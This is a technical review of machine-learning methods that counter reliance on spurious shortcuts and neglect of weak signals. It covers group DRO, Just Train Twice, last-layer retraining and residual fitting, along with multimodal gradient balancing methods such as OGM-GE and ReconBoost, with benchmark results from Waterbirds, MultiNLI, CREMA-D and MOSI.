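A network that neglects a weak signal makes most of its errors where the dominant signal points to the wrong answer, so several remedies give those cases more weight in training. Researchers developed these remedies for classifiers that rely on a spurious feature, and often test them on Waterbirds, a dataset of birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds. Its 4,795 training images show 3,498 landbirds on land, 1,057 waterbirds on water, 184 landbirds on water and only 56 waterbirds on land.

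### Known groups

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, replace the average loss by the loss of the worst group. Their method, group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO), minimises

$$\max_g L_g=\max_{q}\sum_g q_g L_g ,$$

where the weights $q_g$ are at least zero and add up to 1. The two sides are equal because the largest sum puts all the weight on the worst group. Switching abruptly to the worst group at every step can make training unstable, so group DRO moves the weights gradually. At each step it draws an example from some group $g$, multiplies $q_g$ by $e^{\eta_q\ell}$, where $\ell$ is the example's loss and $\eta_q$ a step size, and rescales all the weights to add up to 1. It then takes an ordinary gradient step, multiplied by $q_g$. If one group's loss stays 2 units above another's and $\eta_q$ is 0.01,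 its relative weight grows about sevenfold over 100 draws from each.

The new objective is not enough by itself because a large network can fit every training example, including the 56 waterbirds on land, which brings even the worst group's training loss close to zero. Sagawa and colleagues had to prevent this perfect fit with a strong penalty on the weights or by ending training early. The table gives worst-group accuracy on the Waterbirds test pictures.

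| Training | Average loss | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|
| Usual settings, to convergence | 60.0% | 76.9% |
| Strong penalty on the weights | 21.3% | 84.6% |
| Early stopping | 6.7% | 86.0% |

Both restrictions made ordinary training much worse, because a network that can't fit every example misclassifies examples from the small groups first. With more tuning, group DRO reached a worst-group accuracy of 91.4%, compared with 63.7% for ordinary training and 88.0% for drawing examples equally often from every group. Average accuracy fell from 97.0% to 93.5%.

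Equal sampling did worse than ordinary training on MultiNLI, where the task is to decide whether one sentence contradicts, follows from or is neutral towards another, and words such as "never" are a shortcut for contradiction. Worst-group accuracy was 64.8% with equal sampling, 66.4% with ordinary training and 77.7% with group DRO. Equal sampling uses fixed weights, regardless of how hard each group is to fit. But group DRO needs a group label for every training example, so someone has to identify the shortcut and label it throughout the data.

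### Inferring the hard cases from early errors

Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, avoid most of this labelling. Their method (JTT) works as follows.

1. Train a network on the average loss for a limited number of passes, $T$, so that it can't memorise the exceptions.
2. Collect the training examples it misclassifies in an error set $E$.
3. Train a second network, counting each example in the error set $\lambda$ times:
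$$J=\lambda\sum_{i\in E}\ell_i+\sum_{i\notin E}\ell_i .$$
4. Repeat with different values of $T$, $\lambda$ and the other settings, and keep the network with the best worst-group accuracy on a validation set that has group labels.

A small example shows how $\lambda$ changes the gradient. A dataset has 1,000 examples with labels $y=\pm1$, a core input that always equals $y$, and a shortcut input that equals $3y$ in 950 examples and $-3y$ in the other 50. A linear classifier with cross-entropy loss starts with both weights at zero, so every example has a gradient weight of 0.5. After one step, it misclassifies only the 50 exceptions, which become the error set. The table gives the average push on each weight at the start of the second training run.

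| $\lambda$ | Exceptions' share of the total weight | Push on the shortcut | Push on the core input |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 1.35 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 34% | 0.47 | 0.50 |
| 19 | 50% | 0 | 0.50 |
| 50 | 72% | −0.67 | 0.50 |

Without reweighting, the initial gradient for the shortcut is 2.7 times that for the core input. When the exceptions are weighted by $\lambda=19$, they balance the other examples and the shortcut's initial gradient is zero. At larger values, the classifier starts to use the shortcut in reverse, which is one reason $\lambda$ needs careful tuning.

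On Waterbirds, JTT raised worst-group accuracy from 72.6% to 86.7%. *Learning from Failure*, an earlier method that trains both networks at once and biases the first towards easy examples, reached 78.0%. JTT's result depended on using the labelled validation set to choose its settings. When Liu and colleagues chose them by average accuracy instead, worst-group accuracy was only 62.5%. A validation set of 119 pictures was enough to reach 86.9%, but half as many gave 76.0%.

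The error set contained 87.5% of the waterbirds on land, but these made up only 19.1% of the set. Just over half of it must have been waterbirds on water, given the group figures that Liu and colleagues report. The background is a correct clue for these birds, but the first network missed them because waterbirds of any kind are rare in the data. Removing the waterbirds on water from the error set lowered worst-group accuracy to 80.7%, so part of JTT's benefit comes from balancing the classes.

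JTT also assumes that the first network learns the shortcut well before the core feature. As Qiu and colleagues found, the two learning phases can overlap, and upweighting the inferred examples then brought no improvement. Yang, Dziugaite and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Spurious Biases Early in Training through the Lens of Simplicity Bias*, offer a partial answer. They prove that early in training, when a two-layer network is still almost linear, the contributions of the core and spurious features to the output for class $c$ grow in proportion to

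$$\frac{n_c}{n}\,\|v_c\|^2\qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{n_{c,s}-n_{c',s}}{n}\,\|v_s\|^2 .$$

Here $n$ is the number of examples, $n_c$ is the number in the class, and $n_{c,s}$ and $n_{c',s}$ are the numbers with the spurious feature in this class and in the other class. The lengths $\|v_c\|$ and $\|v_s\|$ measure the strengths of the two features.

With two equally common classes, features of equal strength and a spurious feature that is right 95% of the time, the core feature contributes 0.5 to the network's output and the spurious feature contributes 0.45. The network is learning both features at about the same speed, but its output is 0.95 for ordinary examples and 0.05 for exceptions. The exceptions are on the correct side of zero, so a search for errors would miss them, but a method that groups examples by their output could find them if there is little noise. SPARE, proposed by Yang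 and colleagues, groups examples this way in the first few passes and then samples each cluster in inverse proportion to its size. It can run without a labelled validation set. In Qiu and colleagues' tests, however, SPARE also failed to isolate the exceptions when the spurious feature was nearly as complex as the core one.

### Retraining the last layer

The remedies described so far retrain the whole network. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) replace only the last layer, the linear classifier that turns internal features into an answer. They fit the new layer on a small set of examples in which all groups are equally common, using logistic regression with a penalty that sets many weights to zero. This raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 74.9% to 92.9%. The method needs group labels only for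 the small set.

If a new last layer is enough, the rest of the network must already represent the neglected feature. Another experiment supports this. A network trained on Waterbirds pictures in which the background always matched the type of bird scored 38.4% on the worst group. The same network scored 94% on birds with a plain grey background, close to the 95.5% of a network trained only on such pictures. It could recognise the birds but gave the background too much weight.

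These networks were all pretrained on ImageNet, so their bird features may come largely from pretraining. But Kirichenko and colleagues found similar results without pretraining, on pictures that combine a digit with a second image. They could usually recover the second image's class from the network's internal features, even when its answers depended on the digit alone. Recovery was poor only when the digit always matched the label and the second image was a photograph of a car or truck, as in Shah and colleagues' data.

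Other networks never form the feature. In *Peel, Don't Whack*, Alavi (2026) trained an image network from scratch to tell cats from dogs in photographs with four artificial shortcuts, such as a coloured border. Retraining only the last layer on pictures with randomised shortcuts gave a worst-group accuracy of 19.0%, while retraining the whole network on such pictures gave 71.3%. With a pretrained network and a variant of Waterbirds, the corresponding accuracies were much closer, at 95.7% and 98.2%. If last-layer retraining works, then, the network already represented the neglected feature without using it, and if it fails, the feature was probably missing or hard to read out.

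In *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) found that retraining the last layer brought significant gains only when the retraining data were better balanced than the original training data. They varied the ratio of small to large groups from 0.05 to 1, separately for the first training and the retraining. On four standard benchmarks with their natural imbalance, retraining did no better than ordinary training. Retraining had seemed to help even on data as unbalanced as the training set, but they attribute most of that apparent benefit to better balance.

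Some methods create the balance indirectly. Automatic feature reweighting, for example, retrains the last layer with weights proportional to $e^{-\gamma\hat p}$ within each class, where $\hat p$ is the probability that the first network gave to the right answer. With $\gamma=4$, an example with $\hat p=0.05$ counts about 37 times as much as one with $\hat p=0.95$.

### How close class balancing comes

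Balancing the classes requires no knowledge of the shortcut and often provides much of the benefit of specialised methods. Liu and colleagues note that it matches group DRO on CivilComments, a dataset of online comments to be classified as toxic or harmless. Hill and colleagues found that retraining the last layer on balanced classes can recover the best worst-group accuracy of any class-balanced network, even if the original training was badly balanced.

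Yet class balancing does not remove the shortcut. On Waterbirds, it would raise the share of pictures that show a waterbird on land from 1.2% to 2.5%, but the background would still match the bird in 95% of the pictures of each class. The classes in MultiNLI are already balanced, so class balancing cannot help there, and group DRO's improvement of 11 percentage points must come from something else. Comparing a method with class balancing shows how much of its gain comes from using group information.

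### Environments and edited examples

Invariance methods use differences between sources of data, called environments, instead of group labels. Invariant risk minimisation, which Ye and colleagues describe as a principled approach to the general problem, aims to find features that predict equally well in every environment. Suppose a colour matches the label in 90% of pictures from one hospital and 80% from another. The best classifier based on colour needs a weight of 2.2 in the first and 1.4 in the second, so no single weight is best in both. A feature with the same relation to the label in both hospitals has the same best weight in each, so it meets the method's criterion. The method requires knowing which environment each example comes from, and the shortcut's relation to the label has to vary between environments. Two related methods are REx, which compares the losses across environments,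 and EIIL, which is designed to infer the environments from the data.

Counterfactual data break the correlation between the shortcut and the label by changing the suspected shortcut and keeping the label, for instance by pasting the same bird onto a new background. This requires knowing the shortcut and being able to change it without changing anything relevant to the label. In Alavi's variant of Waterbirds, which adds a watermark as a second shortcut, randomising the backgrounds gave a worst-group accuracy of 93.4%, but this fell to 63.4% when 5% of the edits also swapped the bird for one of the other class.

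Identifying the shortcut requires some knowledge beyond the training data. Alavi cites a proof that two causal models can produce identical training data but differ in which feature will remain reliable.

### Several shortcuts at once

Suppressing one shortcut can also strengthen reliance on others, as Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2022) describe in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*. Alavi derives when this lowers accuracy in a linear model whose features are independent given the label. A feature that is right with probability $\rho$ contributes $\log\frac{\rho}{1-\rho}$ for the class it indicates, and the model answers correctly when the contributions for the right class outweigh the rest.

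Suppose the core feature is right 90% of the time, the background 95% and a watermark 80%. They contribute 2.20, 2.94 and 1.39, respectively. The table gives the total for the right class when the core feature is correct, so a negative total means a wrong answer.

| Shortcuts removed | Background misleads | Watermark misleads | Both mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.64 | 3.76 | −2.13 |
| Watermark | −0.75 | 5.14 | −0.75 |
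| Background | 3.58 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Both | 2.20 | 2.20 | 2.20 |

Removing only the watermark makes the model fail when the background misleads, because the watermark's contribution had helped outweigh the background's. The worst group still improves, from −2.13 to −0.75, and in this model it can never get worse. Removing only the background is enough for the model to get every group right, so it isn't always necessary to find every shortcut.

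Experiments on bird photographs agree with the theory. Randomising the watermark raised worst-group accuracy from 66.5% to 85.8%, but lowered accuracy on pictures where only the background was misleading from 91.9% to 86.2%. Randomising both the watermark and the background raised worst-group accuracy to 98.2%. Reweighting can also weaken one shortcut while strengthening another. Yang and colleagues warn that placing a large weight on a few inferred exceptions magnifies any weaker correlation among them. Alavi observed a possible instance on UrbanCars, a benchmark by Li and colleagues in which both the background and a second object correlate with the kind of car. JTT removed the loss of accuracy from misleading backgrounds but increased the loss from misleading objects to 16.4 percentage points.

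Alavi also compared the main remedies under one protocol. The table shows the resulting worst-group accuracies next to those the methods' inventors first reported for Waterbirds.

| Method | What one must know | Waterbirds, first report | Waterbirds, 2026 | UrbanCars, 2026 | CelebA, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | nothing | – | 74.1% | 20.0% | 44.8% |
| Group DRO | groups of all training examples | 91.4% | 86.3% | 80.5% | 87.6% |
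| JTT | groups in a validation set | 86.7% | 80.6% | 71.2% | 49.8% |
| Last-layer retraining | groups in a small set | 92.9% | 92.2% | 86.9% | 89.9% |
| Exact edits | candidate shortcuts and how to edit them | 94.0% | 94.0% | 94.1% | – |

The comparison used one optimiser and the final state of every network, so the lower scores of group DRO and JTT may reflect less tuning, which would fit JTT's known sensitivity to its settings. Last-layer retraining performed best among the older methods. Exact edits did better still, but they are possible only because people assembled these pictures from separate parts. When language and image models proposed and made the edits, worst-group accuracy was lower, at 80.0% on Waterbirds and 72.0% on UrbanCars, mainly because many edits failed to change the background.

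### A valid signal in a forecast

These benchmarks are all classification tasks in which the dominant signal may fail. A forecasting model that ignores a promotion flag has a different problem, because the sales history remains valid and the model should keep using it. Group labels are easier to get in this case, since the promotion calendar shows which time steps have promotions.

In the earlier event example, events occur on 1% of steps. Giving those steps 99 times the usual weight gives them half the total weight. The flag's variance around its new average rises from 0.0099 to 0.25, and gradient descent gets 99% of the way to the flag's best weight in about 180 steps instead of 4,650. With plentiful data, reweighting doesn't change the final forecaster, because the best forecast for each value of the flag doesn't depend on how often that value occurs. With only 1,000 steps, ten events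 carry half the weight, so the estimate of the history's influence becomes about as noisy as one from 40 equally weighted steps. Dividing the flag by its standard deviation would remove the delay without adding this noise.

Reweighting does harm if the forecaster can't read the flag at all. The best it can then do under the reweighted loss is to raise every forecast by 0.98. Its mean squared error falls from 3.98 to 1.06 on event steps but rises from 0.058 to 1.06 on ordinary steps. Overall, this is worse than always predicting the series' mean. Group DRO would choose the same forecaster, because Group DRO minimises the larger of the two errors. A system whose text branch gives the same output for every text has a similar problem, unless training can make that output depend on the text.

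Finding the important steps by the size of their forecast errors works only when the effect is large. The event shifts the series by 2, about eight times the standard deviation of the noise, so nearly all events would be among the steps where a forecaster that uses only history makes its largest errors. If the shift were 0.3, only about 9% of the steps in the worst 1% would be events, and the errors at the rest would come from noise that no forecaster could predict.

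Last-layer retraining carries over more easily if the network's internal features contain the weak signal. But Kirichenko and colleagues retrain on balanced data, which are meant to make the dominant signal uninformative. On Waterbirds, this lowered average accuracy on the training mix of groups from 98.1% to 94.2%. If a forecaster's history stays valid, the retraining data should therefore contain more of the decisive cases while keeping the history's usual relation to the target.

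## Remedies that give the weak signal its own target or gradient

Reweighting changes how much each example counts, but every part of the network still learns from the same target. Some other remedies train a second model on the errors of a first model that used only the dominant signal. Others keep the shared target but change the size of the gradient that reaches each input's part of the network.

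### Training on the residual

Let $x_1$ be the dominant input and $x_2$ the weak one. One first fits a model $f_1$ to the target from $x_1$ alone, then fits a second model $f_2$ to the residual:

$$r=y-f_1(x_1),\qquad f_2=\arg\min_f\ \mathbb{E}\big[(r-f(x_2))^2\big],\qquad \hat y=f_1(x_1)+f_2(x_2).$$

In the earlier example, the event accounts for 4% of the variance of the series but 41% of the variance of the residual. Training a second model on the residual doesn't increase the flag's gradient, because under squared loss, learning the history never reduced it. But the second model has its own training run, so nobody can mistake the plateau after the first model learns the history for the end of training.

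Correlation between the inputs weakens the method, because $f_1$ then uses $x_1$ as a proxy for part of $x_2$. In a linear model whose inputs have correlation $\rho$, a single residual fit achieves only $1-\rho^2$ of the improvement from fitting both inputs together, or 36% when $\rho = 0.8$. Giving $f_2$ both inputs, or refitting the two models in turn, recovers the rest. Overfitting can also defeat the method. If $f_1$ fits its training targets exactly, the residuals are zero and $f_2$ has nothing to learn, so the residuals should come from examples that $f_1$ did not train on.

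Gradient boosting repeats the residual step many times with small models, training each one to predict the negative gradient of the loss with respect to the current prediction. For squared loss, this target is the residual, and for cross-entropy it is the label (0 or 1) minus the predicted probability. REST-TS, the forecaster that trains its text branch on the errors of a numerical one, uses the same kind of target.

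### Products of experts

The same two stages can remove a shortcut if one discards the first model after training. He, Zha and Wang (2019), in *Unlearn Dataset Bias in Natural Language Inference by Fitting the Residual*, did this for sentence-pair tasks such as MultiNLI, where negation words are a shortcut for contradiction. They trained one model only on features known to act as shortcuts, then trained a second on what the first could not predict.

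For classifiers, adding the log-probabilities of two models amounts to multiplying their probabilities, which gives a product of experts:

$$p(y\mid x)\ \propto\ p_b(y\mid x)\;p_d(y\mid x).$$

Here $p_b$ is the biased model, whose weights stay fixed, and $p_d$ is the model in training. *Improving Bias Mitigation through Bias Experts in Natural Language Understanding* (2023) explains that examples the biased model gets right then count for less. Suppose a shortcut is right in 95% of the examples and $p_b$ gives the shortcut's answer a probability of 0.95. While $p_d$ still gives two classes equal probability, an example where the shortcut is right has a gradient weight of 0.05, and an exception has a weight of 0.95. The ratio is 19, the same factor that balanced the exceptions in the earlier example of Just Train Twice, but here it doesn't have to be tuned.

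*Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) reports results on SNLI, a standard collection of sentence pairs. The biased model received only one sentence of each pair and was right 45.8% of the time. Product-of-experts training reduced the main model's accuracy only slightly, from 89.3% to 89.1%, but lowered its agreement with the biased model from 49.85% to 45.0%. A perfect classifier would agree with the biased model 45.8% of the time, so the excess agreement disappeared. These figures do not show whether the main model became more accurate on pairs where the bias misleads.

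If the dominant signal remains valid, a forecaster would keep the first model and add its prediction to that of the model trained on the residuals. Residual training can therefore address both shortcuts and crowding out, but someone has to decide which problem is present.

### Predicting the change in an action

*Resolving Copycat Problems in Visual Imitation Learning via Residual Action Prediction* (Chuang, Yang and colleagues, 2022) applies residual targets to driving policies that repeat their previous action. The first-stage forecast is the previous action $a_{t-1}$, so the residual is the change $r_t=a_t-a_{t-1}$. A memory network is trained to predict this change from the last seven camera frames. A policy network then predicts the action itself from the current frame and the memory network's internal features, $m_t$. A stop-gradient prevents the policy's errors from changing the memory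 network.

Ideally, the features would contain as much information as possible about the current action beyond what the previous one provides. That quantity is hard to optimise directly, but it has a simpler lower bound. Once $a_{t-1}$ is known, $a_t$ and $r_t$ carry the same information, and knowing $a_{t-1}$ in addition to $m_t$ can't increase the uncertainty about $r_t$. Therefore

$$I(m_t;a_t\mid a_{t-1})=H(r_t\mid a_{t-1})-H(r_t\mid m_t,a_{t-1})\ \ge\ H(r_t\mid a_{t-1})-H(r_t\mid m_t).$$

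Only the last term depends on the network, and training the network to predict $r_t$ reduces it.

Chuang and colleagues tested the policies in CARLA, a driving simulator, on 25 routes in four kinds of weather. In dense traffic, a policy given only the current frame completed 13.1 drives on average, an ordinary policy given the history completed 34.1, and theirs completed 52.0. Wen and colleagues' adversarial method, which had earlier been unsuccessful on images, completed only 31.2. In an unfamiliar town, the new method raised the average from 15.3 to 25.7.

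The residual target explains only part of this gain. The policy completed 41.3 drives when Chuang and colleagues trained the memory network to predict the current action instead of the change in action. It completed 47.0 when they trained the network to predict the previous action, which is the information the method should remove. That result is about 70% of the way from the ordinary policy to the full method, so much of the benefit seems to come from the separate pathway for the history. The memory network alone completed no drives, whether its output was added to the previous action or a controller learned from its features.

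They also replaced the history with copies of the current frame, which makes a moving car look stationary. When the car was moving and the policy had originally chosen to keep going, the swap made the ordinary policy stop 40.9% of the time and the new one 16.2%. This is evidence, separate from the number of completed drives, that the new policy copies less.

### A smaller residual that a network failed to predict

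A second model helps only if it predicts the residual better than a constant zero. Lian, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Signal Simplification Is Not Predictive Simplification*, describe a case in which it did not. They forecast the volatility of three funds and two companies' shares, measured over the last six hourly observations. Their first model was linear and used the latest volatility value and its averages over three and six observations. The second was an LSTM, a neural network for sequences, which received only the linear model's past errors.

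| Forecaster | Mean squared error |
|---|---|
| Linear model | 0.3049 |
| Linear model plus network trained on its residuals | 0.3594 |
| Network trained on the original series | 0.2649 |

By the usual signs, the linear model had prepared the data well. In training, its residuals had 82% less variance than the target, and neighbouring residuals were almost uncorrelated. But the network's correction raised the error for all five assets, by 17.9% on average. This happened even though Lian and colleagues chose each network's size and length of history by its error in the evaluation period, which should have favoured the networks.

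The residual can be written as $r=g+u$, where $g$ is predictable from the data and $u$ is not. A good first model can remove more of $g$ than of $u$, which leaves a residual that is smaller but harder to predict.

In this case, though, the residual was still partly predictable. Forecast errors six steps apart had a correlation of −0.37, probably because a large price movement enters the six-observation measure and drops out six steps later. A linear correction based on this correlation alone would have removed about $0.37^2=14\%$ of the squared error, bringing it to roughly 0.263, about as low as the network trained on the original series. The selected networks apparently received only the last five errors, and networks that received 10 or 20 did no better. The study therefore shows that a second stage can do harm, but not that the first stage left nothing to learn. The second stage also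 received no new information, unlike one that reads a promotion flag or a report.

### Taking turns

Hua, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *ReconBoost*, extend boosting to several modalities. The model has one network $\phi_k$ for each modality and adds up their outputs. Training updates one network at a time, with the loss

$$\mathcal L_k=\ell(\phi_k,y)-\lambda\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\Phi_{-k}\,\|\,\phi_k\big),$$

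where $\Phi_{-k}$ is the sum of the other networks' outputs. The divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how much two predictions differ, so the second term rewards a network for disagreeing with the rest. Hua and colleagues show that, with a suitable weight on this term, the update is equivalent to training the network on the other networks' residual. Ordinary boosting keeps every model it has trained, whereas ReconBoost keeps only the latest one for each modality. After each turn, it also updates all the networks together for a while.

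On CREMA-D, a collection of short clips in which actors express six emotions, ReconBoost raised accuracy from 59.5% to 79.8%. Hua and colleagues also trained a simple classifier on each encoder separately. The video encoder scored 26.8% after ordinary joint training, 50.1% after training on video alone, and 73.0% after ReconBoost. The method helped less on MOSI and MOSEI, two collections of video reviews and monologues in which the words reveal most of the speaker's sentiment. Accuracy rose from 76.2% to 78.0% on MOSI and from 66.7% to 68.6% on MOSEI.

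### Slowing down the stronger modality

Gradient balancing keeps one shared target but reduces the gradient of whichever modality, such as sound or video, is performing better. The best-known method is OGM-GE, which Peng, Wei and colleagues designed for late-fusion classifiers in *Balanced Multimodal Learning via On-the-fly Gradient Modulation* (2022).

1. Split the classifier's output into the part that comes from sound and the part that comes from video. From each part alone, compute the probability of the right class for every example, $s_i^a$ and $s_i^v$.
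2. Add these probabilities up over the batch and divide, so that $\rho^a=\sum_i s_i^a/\sum_i s_i^v$, with $\rho^v=1/\rho^a$.
3. If a modality $u$ has a ratio above 1, multiply its encoder's gradient $g^u$ by $k^u=1-\tanh(\alpha\rho^u)$, where $\alpha$ is a setting between 0 and 1. For the other modality, $k^u$ is 1.
4. Add random noise $h^u$ that varies as much as the gradient normally does between batches, then update the weights:

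$$\theta^u\leftarrow\theta^u-\eta\,\big(k^u g^u+h^u\big).$$

Peng and colleagues add noise because shrinking a gradient also reduces its variation, and they cite theory that links this variation to better results on new data. With $\alpha=0.5$, a modality with a ratio of 2 keeps 24% of its gradient. The share kept drops abruptly once the ratio passes 1, so even a modality with the slightest lead keeps only 54%. According to *On-the-fly Modulation for Balanced Multimodal Learning* (2024), a later version of the work, the rule also slows overall training.

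OGM-GE raised accuracy from 51.7% to 61.9% on CREMA-D and from 49.1% to 50.6% on VGGSound, a large collection of everyday sounds with video. But when Peng and colleagues added OGM-GE's noise to ordinary training, without balancing, they got 60.2% and 50.3%. The noise alone thus produced about four fifths of the gain on each dataset. Balancing without noise also helped, reaching 59.0% on CREMA-D, but the combined result is weak evidence that imbalance was the main problem.

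*Boosting Multi-modal Model Performance with Adaptive Gradient Modulation* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2023) extended the idea to other kinds of fusion and to more than two modalities. The method estimates each modality's contribution by replacing the other inputs with zeros. It also compares each modality with its own running average, so it does not push the modalities towards equality.

### Protecting the stronger modality

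Slowing down an encoder can leave it less accurate than ordinary joint training would. Shen, Chen and Zhang (2025) measured this in *AIM* on Kinetics-Sounds, a set of clips of human actions that can be both seen and heard. The sound encoder scored 60.4% when trained alone, 58.6% after ordinary joint training and 55.8% after OGM-GE.

One alternative adds a separate loss for each modality:

$$\mathcal L=\mathcal L_{\text{joint}}+\sum_m\lambda_m\mathcal L_m .$$

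Giving each modality a separate loss means that each encoder keeps a training signal even on examples that the other modality already classifies. Wang and colleagues used separate losses on Kinetics. Modality dropout has the same aim, but it blanks a modality at random during training, as exogenous dropout does with covariates. In Peng and colleagues' comparison on CREMA-D, separate losses reached 56.8% and dropout at most 54.4%.

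Wei, Luo and Luo (2025), in *Boosting Multimodal Learning via Disentangled Gradient Learning*, argue that joint training holds back every encoder, including the strongest. Suppose there are two classes and each of two modalities alone gives the right class odds of 4 to 1. Trained alone, either encoder would have a gradient weight of 0.2. Together they give odds of 16 to 1 and the weight falls to 0.06 for both, so gradient starvation affects both encoders. The argument holds only for examples in which the other modality favours the right class, because a misleading modality increases the gradient.

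One remedy uses the joint loss to update only the fusion layers and the final classifier. Each encoder learns only from its own loss, computed through the same fusion layers with the other modality's features set to zero. On CREMA-D, this raised accuracy from 65.1% to 77.5%, and both encoders did slightly better than encoders trained alone. The drawback is that an encoder's own loss doesn't reward it for extracting synergistic signals, which are useful only in combination, like one of the two coins in the XOR example.

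Shen and colleagues instead adjust training within each network. They point out that some layers and weights learn more slowly than others, so a uniform cut to the stronger modality's gradient also slows parts that have not learned much. Their method, AIM, divides each encoder into blocks by depth. In each block, a learned mask selects the weights that perform poorly, which form an auxiliary block. AIM then trains the original and auxiliary blocks together, giving more influence to blocks with lower scores and to depths where the modalities differ most.

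On Kinetics-Sounds, the sound encoder reached 63.2% under AIM, higher than when it was trained alone. The video encoder reached 37.3%, compared with 30.4% after joint training, and overall accuracy rose from 65.0% to 72.4%. The gain was only 2.6 percentage points on MOSI with transformer encoders, and Shen and colleagues note that balancing methods generally help transformers less.

### The same dataset, four baselines

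These papers all report accuracy on CREMA-D, but they start from very different baselines.

| Results from | Sound alone | Video alone | Ordinary joint training | OGM-GE | Gain from OGM-GE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peng and colleagues | 52.5% | 41.9% | 51.7% | 61.9% | 10.2 |
| Hua and colleagues | 56.7% | 50.1% | 59.5% | 65.6% | 6.1 |
| Wei and colleagues | 62.2% | 68.2% | 65.1% | 68.8% | 3.7 |
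| Shen and colleagues | 63.2% | 68.2% | 67.5% | 69.0% | 1.5 |

The benefit of OGM-GE shrinks to almost nothing as ordinary joint training improves. Part of the original gain may therefore have come from compensating for training that was poor for other reasons. The experiments differ in several settings, so the table doesn't show what those reasons were.

The papers' results also differ on which modality is stronger. Sound alone performs better than video alone in the two earlier papers but worse in the two later ones. On Kinetics-Sounds, Wei and colleagues found video stronger (54.6% to 48.7%), while Shen and colleagues found sound stronger (60.4% to 37.8%). Which modality dominates thus depends on the training as well as the data, and a method that suppresses the dominant modality may be suppressing the more informative one.

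### A controlled test on sentiment

Kaffeza, Georgiou and Potamianos (2026), in *The Illusion of Balanced Multimodal Sentiment Analysis*, compared balancing methods under equal conditions on MOSI and MOSEI. Every method used the same small networks with late fusion on fixed text, sound and video features. They tuned the learning rate separately for each method and averaged the results over five runs. The table gives the accuracy of ordinary joint training and each method's difference from it in percentage points.

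| Method | MOSI, sound and video | MOSI, text and video | MOSEI, sound and video | MOSEI, text and video |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary joint training | 54.93% | 74.35% | 32.55% | 43.99% |
| OGM-GE | −2.45 | −0.85 | −0.15 | −0.41 |
| Adaptive gradient modulation | −1.20 | +0.26 | +0.16 | +0.16 |
| ReconBoost | −7.64 | +0.44 | +0.59 | +0.79 |
| Encoders trained separately first | −3.47 | +1.37 | 0.00 | +1.23 |

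No method reliably beat ordinary joint training. With text and video, the best results came from training each encoder separately and then fine-tuning them together, which involves no balancing. ReconBoost's gain on MOSEI with text and video disappeared when Kaffeza and colleagues replaced the Adam optimiser with SGD.

They argue that this happens because losses and gradients reflect how fast a network learns from a modality, which can differ from how useful that modality is on new data. In one artificial task, the quickly learned modality remained valid in the test data, and OGM-GE lowered accuracy from 99.2% to 97.4% by suppressing it. In another, the quickly learned modality was a shortcut that failed in the test data. OGM-GE suppressed it too, but accuracy stayed at 10.1%. The training signals looked similar in both tasks, so no rule based on them could have handled both tasks correctly.

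Another task tested synergy. In each example, a hidden switch determined whether modality A or modality B contained the answer, and finding the switch required combining a bit from each. Accuracy was close to 50% with either modality alone and 88% with both. OGM, which is OGM-GE without the noise, lowered this to 76%, although neither modality was ahead and there was no imbalance to correct. The jump in the update rule may explain the damage, because a modality that leads slightly by chance in one batch loses a large part of its gradient. Residual fitting would also fail here unless the second model received both inputs.

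Kaffeza and colleagues also argue that no single weighting of the modalities can suit every example. With the encoders fixed, the best single weighting for the whole MOSI test set gave 79.9% accuracy, while choosing the best weighting for each example gave 88.6%. On MOSEI, the figures were 81.8% and 89.6%. These gaps of about 8 points are an upper limit on the gain, and probably a generous one, because the weighting for each example was chosen using the correct answer. If text were right 80% of the time and the other input were a coin toss, picking whichever was right would give 90% accuracy, even though the coin toss contains no information.

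They recommend measuring each modality's value on held-out data instead of during training. That would detect a modality the network has merely memorised, but not a shortcut that also works in the held-out data.

The large gains on CREMA-D and the lack of gains on the sentiment data can both be correct. In Wei and colleagues' experiments, the video encoder scored 36.7% after joint training and 68.2% when trained alone, so the jointly trained network had learned little from an informative input. In the sentiment data, text is more informative than the other inputs, and the fixed features leave less for the encoders to learn.

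### If the weak input is only noise

Residual fitting requires someone to know which input is dominant, and it assumes that the other input can predict some of the remaining error. Gradient balancing identifies the dominant input automatically, but it assumes that this dominance should be corrected.

If the weak input is useless, residual fitting does little harm. The first model is unchanged, and the second adds only its own estimation error, about 5% of the noise variance for 50 linear inputs and 1,000 examples. One can also discard the second model if it doesn't improve forecasts on held-out data. This check would have revealed the failure in the volatility study.

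Balancing can do more harm when it changes how the stronger encoder learns. Suppose there are six classes. The sound encoder gives the correct class a probability of 0.8, and the video encoder, whose input is noise, gives it 1/6. The ratio is 4.8, and with $\alpha=0.5$ the sound encoder keeps less than 2% of its gradient. As the encoder improves, its gradient shrinks further, so it learns less. This doesn't always reduce accuracy. When Kaffeza and colleagues paired a perfectly informative modality with pure noise, accuracy was 100% with and without OGM. But that task was easy, and the slowed encoder could miss more on a harder one.

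### Whether the weak input caused the gain

Apart from Chuang and colleagues' test with a frozen history, the evidence for these methods is mostly the accuracy of the whole model or of each encoder separately. Even if a video encoder is accurate on its own, the final answer may not depend on the video. Shuffling the weak modality between test examples would test for this dependence. Li and colleagues mention a 2021 score based on such shuffling, but the main comparisons in the balancing papers do not shuffle the weak modality.

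Some results are convincing without that test. Wei and colleagues' model scored 77.5% on CREMA-D, while its better modality alone scored 69.1%, so the model must combine the two modalities. OGM-GE's 1.5-point gain on VGGSound is more doubtful, since noise in the gradients produced most of it. Shuffling the video between test clips for models trained with and without OGM-GE would show whether balancing had made the model rely more on the video.
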